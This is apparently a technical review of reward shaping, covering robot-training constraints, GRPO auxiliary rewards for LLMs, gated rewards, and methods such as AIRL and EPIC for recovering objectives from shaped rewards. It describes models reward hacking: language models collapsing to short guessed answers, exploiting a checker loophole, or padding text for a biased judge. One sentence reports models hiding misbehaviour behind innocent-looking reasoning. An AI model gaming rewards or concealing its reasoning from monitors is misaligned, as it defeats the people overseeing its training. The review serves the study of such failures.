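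In simulation, the researchers compared the method with five hand-written rewards. To keep the comparison fair, they used only the constraints on final pose and falling. The robot stood up with the constraints but not with any of the rewards. The researchers judged the robot by a pose score that reaches 1 at the target. One of the hand-written rewards was exactly this score, given at the end of the episode, so a mismatch between training and evaluation does not explain its failure. The best of the five also rewarded changes in the score from step to step, much like potential-based shaping without discounting.

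Ishihara and colleagues tried only a few of the rewards that an engineer might use, five in all, and they do not claim that no reward could work. The robot also practiced first from nearly upright poses and then from harder ones. This is close to the gradual training that Sutton and Barto recommend, and it guided the robot without adding anything to the objective. The choice of algorithm mattered too, as two of the four that the researchers tried with constraints failed to learn.

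Adding the other three limits reduced the average maximum leg speed from 3.0 to 1.7 radians per second and the final tilt from several degrees to less than 0.1. The pose score fell slightly, from 0.925 to 0.896, and the body still touched the floor occasionally. The policy then worked on the real robot from all 19 starting poses tested, with no further training.

Constraints suit tasks with a clear standard for success. They are less suitable for tasks where more is always better, such as running as fast as possible, and the researchers suggest combining them with rewards for those. Constraints can also contain hints, such as a rule that a car must stay within 30 centimeters of the lane center.

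### From objectives to fitted weights

Shi and Knox propose a way to design the base reward. The procedure starts with the repeated "why" questions that separate real objectives from hints. The designer then chooses measurable *outcome variables* for each objective, such as trip time in seconds for "minimize time", and selects which to include in the reward. Finally, someone chooses between imaginary outcomes, and a program finds the weights from those choices. Shi and Knox describe and analyze the procedure but report no training experiments or trials with designers.

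With two outcomes, the last step works by repeated halving. Suppose a minute saved is worth between $0 and $1 to a passenger. The first question is whether they would pay $5 to arrive ten minutes sooner. If they would, a minute is worth more than 50 cents to them, so the next question raises the price to $7.50. Seven answers are enough to find the value to within a cent. With more outcomes, the program selects questions that cut through the middle of the remaining possible weights, and the number of questions grows a little faster than the number of outcomes.

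This could prevent the faulty collision penalties that Knox and colleagues found in driving rewards, but it relies on accurate answers. The program is limited to questions that earlier answers have left open, so the answers can never contradict each other. A single mistaken answer would rule out the correct weights, and the error would go undetected.

The procedure for choosing which variables to include could bring hints back into the reward. To reduce measurement, it can leave out a variable if the reward already includes everything that directly causes it. The causes of an outcome are often ways of achieving it. If a designer's diagram showed speed, lane position and distance from other cars as the only causes of collisions, and these were easier to measure, the procedure could select them and leave out collisions. The resulting reward would be much like the shaped rewards the procedure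 is meant to replace.

Shi and Knox also let designers add shaping terms if the chosen outcomes give the learner too little feedback. They do not require those terms to be potential-based, so the added terms could still change the best policy.

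## Auxiliary rewards in language model training

Developers of language models routinely add shaping terms that are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. A mathematics model might receive one reward for a correct answer and a second, *auxiliary* reward for a short one. Developers usually define the two separately, but the model is trained on their sum, which can teach it to stop solving problems even if each reward is sensible on its own.

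### Rewards for checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, software can often check a model's work by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. The checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers call training on this reward *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model is the policy, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and a complete response is an episode.

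A common algorithm for this training is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and the algorithm gives each response an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

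Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, only the relative spacing of the rewards matters. If the two best responses earned 0.01 instead of 1, and the other six still earned 0, their advantages would again be 1.73. A small auxiliary reward can therefore have a much larger effect than its weight suggests.

### What developers add

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* sorts the added rewards by what they target: length, format, style, readability and step-by-step progress. Some developers also reward the choice of language. A model can earn most of these without doing the task:

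| Target | Typical reward or penalty | Easy way to score well |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Penalty for running over a token limit | Guess without working |
| Format | Reward for putting the answer between the right markers | Fill in the template with a wrong answer |
| Language | Reward for reasoning in the user's language | Reason badly in that language |
| Style and readability | Score for tone, grammar or clarity | Write fluent nonsense |
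| Progress | Credit for good intermediate steps | Imitate the look of careful reasoning |

In an early example from January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training R1-Zero with rewards for accuracy and format. For R1, its successor, it added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. DeepSeek found that the language reward slightly lowered performance but kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read. This arguably made it a second objective rather than a hint for achieving the first.

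When Moonshot AI trained Kimi k1.5, it compared the lengths of responses to the same question. Among correct responses, short ones gained reward and long ones lost it. Wrong responses could also lose reward for being long, but they gained none for being short.

The survey describes two other ways to control length. ThinkPrune gives zero reward to any response over a limit and tightens the limit in stages, while DAPO deducts more the further a response exceeds the limit. LEASH adjusts the weight of its length penalty automatically, much as Ishihara and colleagues adjusted the limits on their six-legged robot.

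Developers can also penalize what a model writes while reasoning. The survey cites work by Baker and others in which light penalties sometimes helped, but under heavy penalties models still misbehaved and wrote innocent-looking reasoning that hid it.

### How a plain sum can favor guessing

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to explain how an auxiliary reward can displace the main one. In the model, a policy can do nothing useful, pursue the auxiliary reward or pursue the main one. In a mathematics task with a reward for brevity, pursuing the auxiliary reward is like making a quick guess, and pursuing the main one is like writing a full solution.

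The task has two parameters. The *compatibility*, η (eta), is the chance that a response earns both rewards. The *primary success rate*, ρ (rho), is the chance that a full solution is correct when it does not earn both.

| Choice | Chance of being correct | Chance of being short |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 0 |
| Quick guess | η | 1 |
| Full solution | η + (1 − η)ρ | η |

With η at 0.1 and ρ at 0.9, a full solution is correct 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 91% of the time and a guess only 10% of the time. If each reward is worth 1, the expected sums are:

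quick guess = 0.10 + 1.00 = 1.10

full solution = 0.91 + 0.10 = 1.01

Guessing earns a larger total reward, even though the total includes a full point for correctness. The difference is (1 − η)(1 − ρ), which is 0.09 here and is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. Guessing earns more because it gets its reward every time, while an honest attempt sometimes fails.

Li and colleagues' first theorem covers any *symmetric* rule, meaning one that treats the two rewards alike, as long as earning one reward scores higher than earning none and earning both scores at least as high as earning one. Under any such rule, GRPO training in their three-choice model leads to a policy that always chooses the quick guess, whatever the starting policy.

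The decline can come late in training. In one calculation, the policy starts with 45% full solutions, 5% guesses and 50% useless responses. Full solutions become more common at first because they are much better than useless responses, but guesses eventually dominate. Suppose the real value of a response is 0.9 for correctness plus 0.1 for brevity. The policy's average value first rises, then falls toward 0.19, so a developer who stopped training early might see only the improvement. A policy of full solutions would average 0.83.

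The theorem models the average GRPO update, so it leaves out random variation in which responses the model samples. Its three choices also don't include solving problems briefly, which a real model might learn to do. If a fourth choice earned both rewards 60% of the time, its expected sum would be 1.20, and the plain sum would favor it over guessing. The theorem therefore does not show that every brevity reward ruins accuracy. The danger is that the less important goal is much easier to reach, as when a reward conflates means and ends.

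### Why hard problems are most exposed

An obvious remedy is to give the auxiliary reward a smaller weight, w. The expected rewards become:

quick guess = η + w

full solution = η + (1 − η)ρ + wη

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (1 − η)(w − ρ), so guessing earns more reward whenever w is greater than ρ. The compatibility doesn't affect this threshold. A weight of 0.5 is safe on a problem where ρ is 0.9 but not on one where ρ is 0.3. Training sets mix easy and hard problems, so a single weight would have to be below the lowest ρ to be safe on all of them, and that may be close to zero.

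This threshold is exact for algorithms that follow expected reward, such as Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. In ordinary GRPO, which does, the small weight works as intended only when the group contains a correct answer. If all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong, two of them are short, and brevity earns 0.01, the short responses have an advantage of 1.73, the same as two correct answers would have had in the earlier example. If one of the long responses had been correct and earned 1, the two short ones would have had an advantage of −0.36 instead.

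A model that solves a problem on 10% of its attempts will fail eight attempts in a row about 43% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a model that solves it on half its attempts. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) find that GRPO with a correct-or-wrong reward has a related bias, implicitly giving more weight to questions that the model already answers well.

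Li and colleagues calculated the largest safe weight for GRPO when no response can earn both rewards:

| ρ | Threshold by expected reward | GRPO, starting with 85% full solutions | GRPO, starting with 60% guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A 1 means every weight below 1 was safe, and a 0 means guessing won at every weight tested, down to 0.001. GRPO is therefore safe at larger weights than the simple rule allows on easy problems, but only at smaller weights on hard ones. On hard problems, the result can also depend on the model's tendencies before training.

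### Nine-token answers

To test this in real training, Li and colleagues trained several language models on difficult mathematics problems. Besides the reward for a correct answer, the models could earn a reward for using fewer than 200 tokens. The main measure was *pass@4*, an estimate of how often at least one of four attempts is correct. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters:

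| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average tokens | Responses both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Reward only if correct and short | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Brevity rewarded only if correct (the gate) | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

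When trained on the plain sum of the rewards, the model learned to write the answer template and a guessed number. Giving the brevity reward only a tenth of the total weight did not change this.

Rewarding only responses that were both correct and short did no better. This rule gives no reward for a short wrong answer, but it also gives none for a long correct one, so training does not favor a full solution over a guess. In the small model above, both choices would receive 0.10. ThinkPrune uses a similar rule but tightens its limit in stages, which may avoid cutting off most correct solutions at the start.

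The original model's score is low partly because Li and colleagues limited these responses to 512 tokens. Its responses averaged 497 tokens, so many were cut off before they finished. With such a limit, a correctness reward already penalizes long solutions heavily. Li and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B, with a limit of 4,096 tokens and a brevity reward for using fewer than 512. The plain sum reduced accuracy less in that experiment. Final accuracy was 58%, compared with 71% for correctness alone and 66% with the gate, although the model trained on the plain sum gave nine-token answers for a while early in training.

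A second test rewarded negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems. This reward imitates a loophole in a faulty checker. When the rewards were simply added, Qwen3-4B gave negative answers almost every time, and its pass@4 fell to 0.041. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 prevented the collapse in Qwen3-4B, with a pass@4 of 0.616, but not in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 0.040. A weight that is safe for one model may therefore fail for another. Qwen3-30B stayed close to its normal accuracy for most of training, then fell to 4%.

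The researchers found the same problem in programming. Qwen3-4B had a pass@4 of 0.593 when trained only to pass tests. Adding a reward for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds reduced it to 0.350, because the model wrote fast programs that didn't work. With the gate, pass@4 was 0.595, and the average running time fell from 486 to 434 milliseconds.

Several more elaborate remedies also failed in the brevity test on both smaller Qwen models, including standardizing each reward separately before adding them and adjusting the auxiliary weight during training. A weak penalty for departing from the original model didn't prevent the collapse, while a strong one kept the model from learning much.

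Llama-3.1-8B did not collapse when trained with a plain sum and a 128-token threshold. It learned to reason within the limit and was correct on 55% to 62% of its attempts, well below the 77% it reached when trained on correctness alone. This shows that a language model can sometimes find the short solutions that the three-choice model leaves out.

### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct

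Li and colleagues' gate multiplies the rewards instead of adding them:

reward = main × (1 + λ × auxiliary) / (1 + λ)

Both rewards are 0 or 1, and λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ at 1, a short correct answer earns 1, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a wrong answer earns 0. In the small model with η at 0.1 and ρ at 0.9, a quick guess now earns 0.10 on average and a full solution earns 0.505. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO ends up always choosing the full solution, for any positive λ and any starting policy, as long as ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

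The gate also matches what people want more closely. Someone who prefers short correct answers to long ones rarely wants a short wrong answer, but a plain sum gives a short wrong answer the same reward as a long correct one.

But the gate still lets a model trade accuracy for brevity. With λ at 1, a long correct answer is worth half as much as a short one, so short answers earn more on average whenever they are more than half as accurate as long ones. If a model is correct 60% of the time with long answers and 35% with short ones, long answers earn 0.30 on average and short ones earn 0.35. With λ at 0.25, a long correct answer is worth 0.8, and short answers would have to be correct more than 48% of the time to earn more. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because in the three-choice model a guess and a full solution are equally likely to be both correct and short.

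This tradeoff may explain why Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was about five points lower with the gate than with correctness alone. On Qwen3-1.7B, 39% of the responses under the gate were short and wrong. That model's accuracy was between 25% and 28% for values of λ from 0.25 to 4, with no clear trend, compared with 31% for correctness alone.

The gate also requires someone to identify the main reward. Li and colleagues automate this by training briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that changes the model least, because they expect an easily exploited reward to produce unusual behavior quickly. This method picked correctness in every test. They acknowledge that a small change does not guarantee that a reward matches what people want, and most developers would know which reward was the main one anyway. If the rewards had already been combined into one score, developers would have to separate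 them before applying the gate.

Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, found similar support for gating when they wanted longer responses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to make yes-or-no judgments about content at Netflix, such as whether a user's request was sensitive. With a reward for correct labels alone, the model reasoned less and became less accurate. They then tried three ways of rewarding length:

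| Reward | F1 score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.805 | About 300 |
| Correct label only | 0.749 | About 170 |
| Label, plus a bonus for every token | 0.210 | 8,192 |
| Label, minus a penalty for falling short of a target length | 0.760 | About 990 |
| Label, plus a length bonus only if correct and under the target | 0.851 | About 980 |

The F1 score weights yes and no answers equally and has a maximum of 1. With the unlimited bonus, the model wrote repetitive nonsense until it reached the length limit. With the penalty, it wrote coherent but useless text up to the same limit. Only the model trained with the gated bonus outperformed the original model. The rewards ranked in the same order on a second task, with smaller differences. The successful reward also used a different formula from the others, so the gate may not account for the whole improvement.

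Discounting could have a similar effect without a separate length reward. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token, a correct answer would be worth 0.82 after 200 tokens and 0.37 after 1,000, while a wrong answer would earn nothing at any length. Discounting can therefore favor brevity without rewarding short wrong answers, although it could still make a model somewhat less accurate. According to the survey, nearly all language model training leaves rewards undiscounted, and this use of discounting is largely unexplored.

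### A length reward that repaired a faulty judge

Auxiliary rewards can also make the overall objective more accurate. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained models to write instructions for tasks such as cooking a recipe or selling a share of an apartment. No program could carry out the instructions to check them, so another language model judged them, giving a reward of 1 if it found no failure, such as a missing step, that was serious enough to prevent success.

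Chang and colleagues added a reward for correctly numbered steps and another for staying close to the length of a reference answer. Responses within 20% of that length earned the full length reward. Beyond that range, the reward fell quickly:

length reward = exp(−5 × (|r − 1| − 0.2) / 0.8)

Here r is the response's length divided by the reference length. A response 34% too long earns 0.42 and one 53% too long earns 0.13. They trained two models with and without this reward and scored the results with the same judge:

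| Model | Score before training | Score with length reward | Score without length reward | Length without it, relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3% | 43.5% | 54.4% | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5% | 48.6% | 67.0% | 1.53 |

Both models scored lower with the length reward, but this may not reflect worse instructions, because the judge was known to favor long responses. In earlier tests, rewriting instructions in more words could raise their scores even when the researchers tried not to add information. A model trained only on the judge's score could therefore increase its reward by padding its instructions, and the length reward removed much of that incentive.

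The evidence does not show how much of the increase in score came from padding. Some of the added words may have been useful details, such as cooking times. Two other judges confirmed that the models trained with the length reward had improved, by roughly 7 to 11 points, but Chang and colleagues report no such check for the wordier models.

They simply added their rewards together, yet the models did not collapse as Li and colleagues' did. This is probably because a good set of instructions can be about as long as the reference, so the models could earn the length reward without sacrificing quality. The models' instructions were also close to the right length before training. When every response in a group earns the same auxiliary reward, that reward raises all the scores equally and doesn't affect the advantages. In Li and colleagues' brevity test, by contrast, the original model had to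 shorten its responses drastically to earn the reward.

This case complicates the advice to keep the base reward separate. Removing the length reward to recover the "real" objective would leave a judge that overvalues long answers. The separation is still useful because it let Chang and colleagues train without the length reward and see what it had been preventing, but readers also need to know that the length reward was meant to correct the judge.

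### Partial credit for search agents

Partial credit makes rewards less sparse by changing how the main reward scores an answer. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, tested two forms of it on a model with 0.8 billion parameters that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. They compared a reward for exact matches with a reward for overlapping words, and with a version of the second that gives at least 0.1 to any properly formatted answer. If the correct answer is "University of Vienna", the rewards are:

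| Response | Exact match | Word overlap | Word overlap with 0.1 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Vienna | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vienna | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Graz | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained the model three times with each reward and tested it on seven sets of questions. Within the first 180 training steps, the best exact-match accuracy averaged 27.1% with the exact-match reward, 30.5% with the word-overlap reward and 30.7% with the 0.1 minimum, compared with 9.2% for the untrained model. The exact-match reward came last in all three comparisons, even though accuracy was measured by exact matches.

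GRPO is a plausible explanation. The model wrote five responses to each question, and when none matched exactly, the exact-match reward gave it nothing to learn from. Word overlap could still distinguish a nearly correct answer from a completely wrong one. Jayadas and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because they did not record how often all five responses failed to match. On questions that required several searches, the model trained on exact matches also failed to finish 22.8% of its attempts, compared with 12.7% for word overlap and 5.0% with the 0.1 minimum.

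The advantage of partial credit is uncertain. If the rewards made no difference, the exact-match reward would come last in all three comparisons by chance one time in 27. In longer runs, the gap narrowed and the exact-match reward came last in only two of three comparisons. The researchers also chose the best version of each model using the same questions they used to report its score. They cite an experiment with larger models in which a word-overlap reward did worse than an exact-match reward because the models stopped giving answers.

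Partial credit can also change which answer earns the most reward. Suppose a model assigns "Paris" and "Rome" each a 50% probability of being correct. Answering "Paris" earns 0.5 on average under either exact match or word overlap. Answering "Paris Rome" earns nothing under exact match but always earns 0.67 under word overlap, because it contains the correct word and one wrong one. The word-overlap reward therefore favors giving both names, which a person asking the question would probably find less helpful.

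The training rewards were not comparable. Early in training, all three versions of the model gave exact answers about 4.5% to 4.8% of the time, but their average rewards were 0.045, 0.072 and 0.113. Jayadas and colleagues therefore ranked the rewards by a separate task metric, as Knox recommends.

### Rescaling a single reward

Some researchers also use "reward shaping" for methods that put one reward through a formula before training. Preference as Reward, or PAR, which Fu, Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025, is an example. It starts with a *reward model*, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, which may already have absorbed some shaping from those choices. The reward model scores the new response and a reference response to the same prompt, and PAR converts the difference, d, to a number between 0 and 1:

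PAR reward = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

A difference of 0 becomes a reward of 0.50, a difference of 2 becomes 0.88 and a difference of 4 becomes 0.98. Raising the difference from 4 to 8 adds less than 0.02, so a model gains little from extreme scores, where the reward model is often least reliable. Fu and colleagues reported that PAR resisted reward hacking through two full passes over the training data.

PAR adds no second goal, so there is no auxiliary reward to remove. Under the usual assumptions about how people choose, its reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference.

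The formula never changes which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher, but it can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy always scores 1 point above the reference, while another scores 4 points above it half the time and 1 point below it the other half. The second has the higher average score, 1.5 against 1. After PAR converts the scores, the first averages 0.73 and the second 0.63, so the steadier policy ranks higher. The developer may well want that, but potential-based shaping would have preserved the original ranking.

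Rescaling cannot fix the problem with correctness and brevity when both rewards are either 0 or 1. Li and colleagues tried a method that applies a similar curve to each reward before adding them. Each converted reward still has only two possible values, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the change, and every response gets the same advantage as under the plain sum. The trained models collapsed in the same way.

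## Recovering the objective from a shaped reward

Researchers have developed methods for inferring the objective from a shaped reward, either by observing the trained agent or by analyzing the reward function. In small problems, they can often remove potential-based shaping, but they have to assume something about the objective to do so.

### Many rewards explain the same behavior

Suppose an observer watches an agent walk straight from A to G in the corridor. The designer may have given it a reward of 1 for reaching G, −1 for every step, or 1 for reaching G plus 0.1 for entering B. All three rewards have the same best policy, so the observer can't tell from that policy which one the designer wrote. Such a reward is only *partially identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data would leave more than one candidate.

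Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what several kinds of evidence leave open, apart from rewards for moves the agent could never make:

| Unlimited evidence of this kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The best policy | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| A policy that makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potential-based shaping, and how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes |
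| Noisy human choices between whole episodes | Potential-based shaping that gives every starting state the same potential |
| Noisy human choices between clips of any length | Nothing |

How often an agent makes a mistake shows how much worse one action is than another. We can't use these mistakes to detect potential-based shaping, because it changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount.

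The other ambiguity in the second row matters when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability. The action is worth 0.5 whether the agent gets a reward of 1 only for heads or only for tails, so the agent behaves the same way in both cases. If the coin later lands heads nine times in ten, the action is worth 0.9 if heads is rewarded and 0.1 if tails is. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from such evidence can be almost arbitrary wherever the outcomes of actions have changed. They suggest collecting evidence from several environments.

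The last row appears to avoid this problem because it assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards inside it. Marklund and colleagues showed that if people also consider what the clip leads to, their judgments will produce a shaped reward.

### Learning the reward and the shaping separately

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from demonstrations. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep shaping out of the result by learning it as a separate function. Their algorithm, AIRL, trains a classifier to tell an expert's moves from the learner's, using a score of this form:

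score = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is meant to be the reward, and h is a potential that accounts for the shaping. The method works as intended only if g depends on the state alone. Fu and colleagues prove that g then equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment is deterministic and meets a condition on how its states connect.

The corridor shows why the restriction matters. With each state's optimal value as its potential, both moves toward G earn 0, stepping back from B earns −0.19, and pressing left at A, which leaves the agent in place, earns −0.09. Suppose a method assigns these rewards to the button pressed in each state. They fit the expert's behavior perfectly. If someone then reverses the controls, pressing right forever keeps the agent at A and earns 0, while pressing left twice reaches G but earns a discounted total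 of about −0.26. An agent trained on these rewards would therefore learn to press right and stay at A, whereas one rewarded for reaching G would learn to press left.

Fu and colleagues found the same difference in randomly generated tasks with 16 states. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and an agent trained on it still behaved optimally after they changed the effects of actions. When the reward could depend on actions, AIRL learned a shaped reward, and an agent trained on it did little better than random after the change. In a harder test, they learned a reward from a four-legged robot running forward, then disabled two of its legs. A policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for one that imitated the original gait.

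The restriction rules out rewards that depend directly on actions, such as a penalty for torque. It also doesn't distinguish hints from goals. A car's position in its lane is part of the state, so if the demonstrations came from a car trained with a lane-keeping bonus, AIRL could correctly recover the bonus as part of the reward.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) instead relies on the analyst to state an assumption that singles out one reward, commonly that doing nothing earns zero. The method estimates how often the agent takes each action, then solves an equation much like the Bellman equation to find the one reward that fits both the behavior and the assumption.

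Under the paper's model of behavior, the logarithm of each action's probability is already a valid reward, so recovering the objective requires an assumption. If an agent goes right 90% of the time and left 10%, rewards of −0.11 and −2.30 explain its behavior exactly but don't show where it is going. These rewards can also be used to compare other policies in the same environment. The analyst needs the full method only to predict behavior under different conditions or to interpret the reward, and the interpretation is only as reliable as the assumption.

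### Searching for the simplest equivalent reward

A reader who has the reward function itself can start from much more than behavior. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use the invariance theorem in reverse. They search over potentials for the equivalent reward that is easiest to understand, then plot that reward instead of the original:

choose Φ to minimize J(r′), where r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

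The *cost*, J, is a stand-in for how hard the reward is to read. Jenner and Gleave try two kinds:

sparsity cost = average of |r′|

smoothness cost = average of |r′ now − r′ at the next step|

The sparsity cost favors rewards that are zero almost everywhere, so a reader has few nonzero rewards to examine. The smoothness cost favors rewards that change little from one step to the next, so a reader can follow the trend. Each cost has a version that replaces the size x of each reward or change with log(1 + x). The potential can be a table or a neural network, and the program adjusts it by gradient descent. The program only needs to evaluate the original reward, so that reward can be handwritten or learned.

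The simplest equivalent reward may not be the one the designer wrote. Take the corridor reward with potentials of 0.5 at A and 0.8 at B, and suppose the search counts all three moves equally and keeps G's potential at zero:

| Move | Shaped reward | Base reward | Reward with the lowest sparsity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | −0.35 | 0 | −0.19 |
| B to G | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
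| Total size | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

The search would return a single small penalty for stepping back. The best policy under this reward is correct, but a reader would see only a rule against retreating, not a goal. A longer corridor would have more steps to penalize. With ten such steps, the penalties would total 1.24, so the single reward of 1 for reaching G would be simpler.

### Results in gridworlds and mountain car

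Jenner and Gleave's gridworlds had 100 squares, which was large enough for the method to work well. In one, the agent earned 1 at a goal square in the corner and nothing elsewhere. They shaped this reward with each of three potentials: the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, and random numbers. The search recovered something close to the original reward in all three cases, with either cost function. It also recovered a reward for following a diagonal path to the goal, even though that reward was not sparse. However, both objectives were simple by design, and a realistic driving objective might not be the simplest reward in its set.

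The method helped much less with rewards that Jenner and Gleave learned in the same gridworlds, some from simulated preferences and others with AIRL. After the search, the goal was usually a little easier to see in the preference-based rewards, but they were still very noisy. The AIRL rewards were further from the true reward. Since the search had worked well on pure shaping, the remaining noise suggests that the learned rewards contained real errors.

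Mountain car, the task with an underpowered car on a hill, has too many possible moves to plot, so Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over five episodes of expert driving. They first shaped the true reward by hand in three ways. In two cases the search recovered the true reward exactly, apart from a constant, and in the third it simplified the shaped reward. They then learned rewards from two sets of simulated preferences. One set was based on the true reward. The other was based on a version shaped by the optimal values, to imitate people who give credit for progress. The search made both learned rewards simpler, especially the one from shaped preferences, but some noise remained. They judged the results by looking at the plots and did not test whether other people understood the simplified rewards better.

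### Shaping that the search cannot remove

The search considers only rewards that differ from the original by potential-based shaping, so it can't undo most of the shaping that designers use. With the bonus of 0.3 for entering B, shuttling forever earned 0.38 more than going straight to G. Potentials change both returns equally, so shuttling would stay 0.38 ahead under every reward the search could find, while under the base reward it is 0.9 behind. The search also can't undo the shaping in many rewards written by language models, such as those in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, which could include penalties for stagnation.

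The simplified reward can still be useful in these cases. It has the same best policy as the shaped reward, and may make the agent's incentive to shuttle easier to notice. But it describes the objective the agent received, which may not be the one the designer intended.

An agent may also learn differently from an equivalent reward, because potential-based shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, as it did in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's mazes. For this reason, Jenner and Gleave warn that an agent trained on the original reward may not behave as one would expect from the simplified reward.

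If the environment will never change, the search could safely consider more rewards, including those that divide reward differently among an action's possible outcomes. This might remove more of the noise, but the resulting reward could mislead in a different environment.

### Comparing a reward with a reference

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, developed a way to measure how far apart two rewards are while ignoring potential-based shaping. Their measure, *EPIC*, first converts each reward R to a standard form:

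C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × m(s′) − m(s) − γ × M

Here m(s) is the average reward for moving from s to a random state with a random action, and M is the average of m over all states. If shaping raises the potential of s, every reward for leaving s falls by the same amount as m(s), so subtracting m(s) cancels the change. The term for s′ works the same way, so two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping have identical standard forms.

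EPIC then calculates the correlation, ρ, between the two standard forms over a sample of moves:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones, and a correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in two simulated mazes, with the wall in a different place in each. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward using moves from a randomly acting agent, then trained new agents on each reward and scored those agents by the true reward.

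| Training reward | Distance from true reward | True return, original maze | True return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from examples of the true reward | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Deliberate trap | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

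A small distance predicted good performance except in the last row. The researchers had built that row's trap by adding a large reward where random movement rarely reached, so it barely affected the EPIC distance. Mixing in moves from an expert raised the distance to 0.40. The policies AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze, at −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained on the finished rewards did badly. The learned rewards were apparently sensible only for the moves those first policies made.

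EPIC needs a reference reward. A designer who has stated a base reward can use EPIC to check the shaping, because a distance well above zero would show that the additions were not purely potential-based. A reader who has only the shaped reward has nothing to compare it with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards and putting more trust in larger groups of similar ones. That could help with random errors, but if all the rewards came from people who gave credit for progress, they might well share the same mistake.

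Later work has refined the distance but still needs a reference. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike any in their training data, where their values are unreliable. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, account for the environment's transitions and prove that their distances give upper and lower bounds on how much return an agent could lose by optimizing the wrong reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that there is little room to improve on these distances. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with comparisons based on few sampled transitions.

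### Atari rewards learned from people

People can shape a reward without writing a formula. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained game-playing agents on rewards learned from choices between clips of about 1.7 seconds. They told the human judges to consider only the outcomes visible in each clip. For comparison, they used simulated judges that chose according to the game's score.

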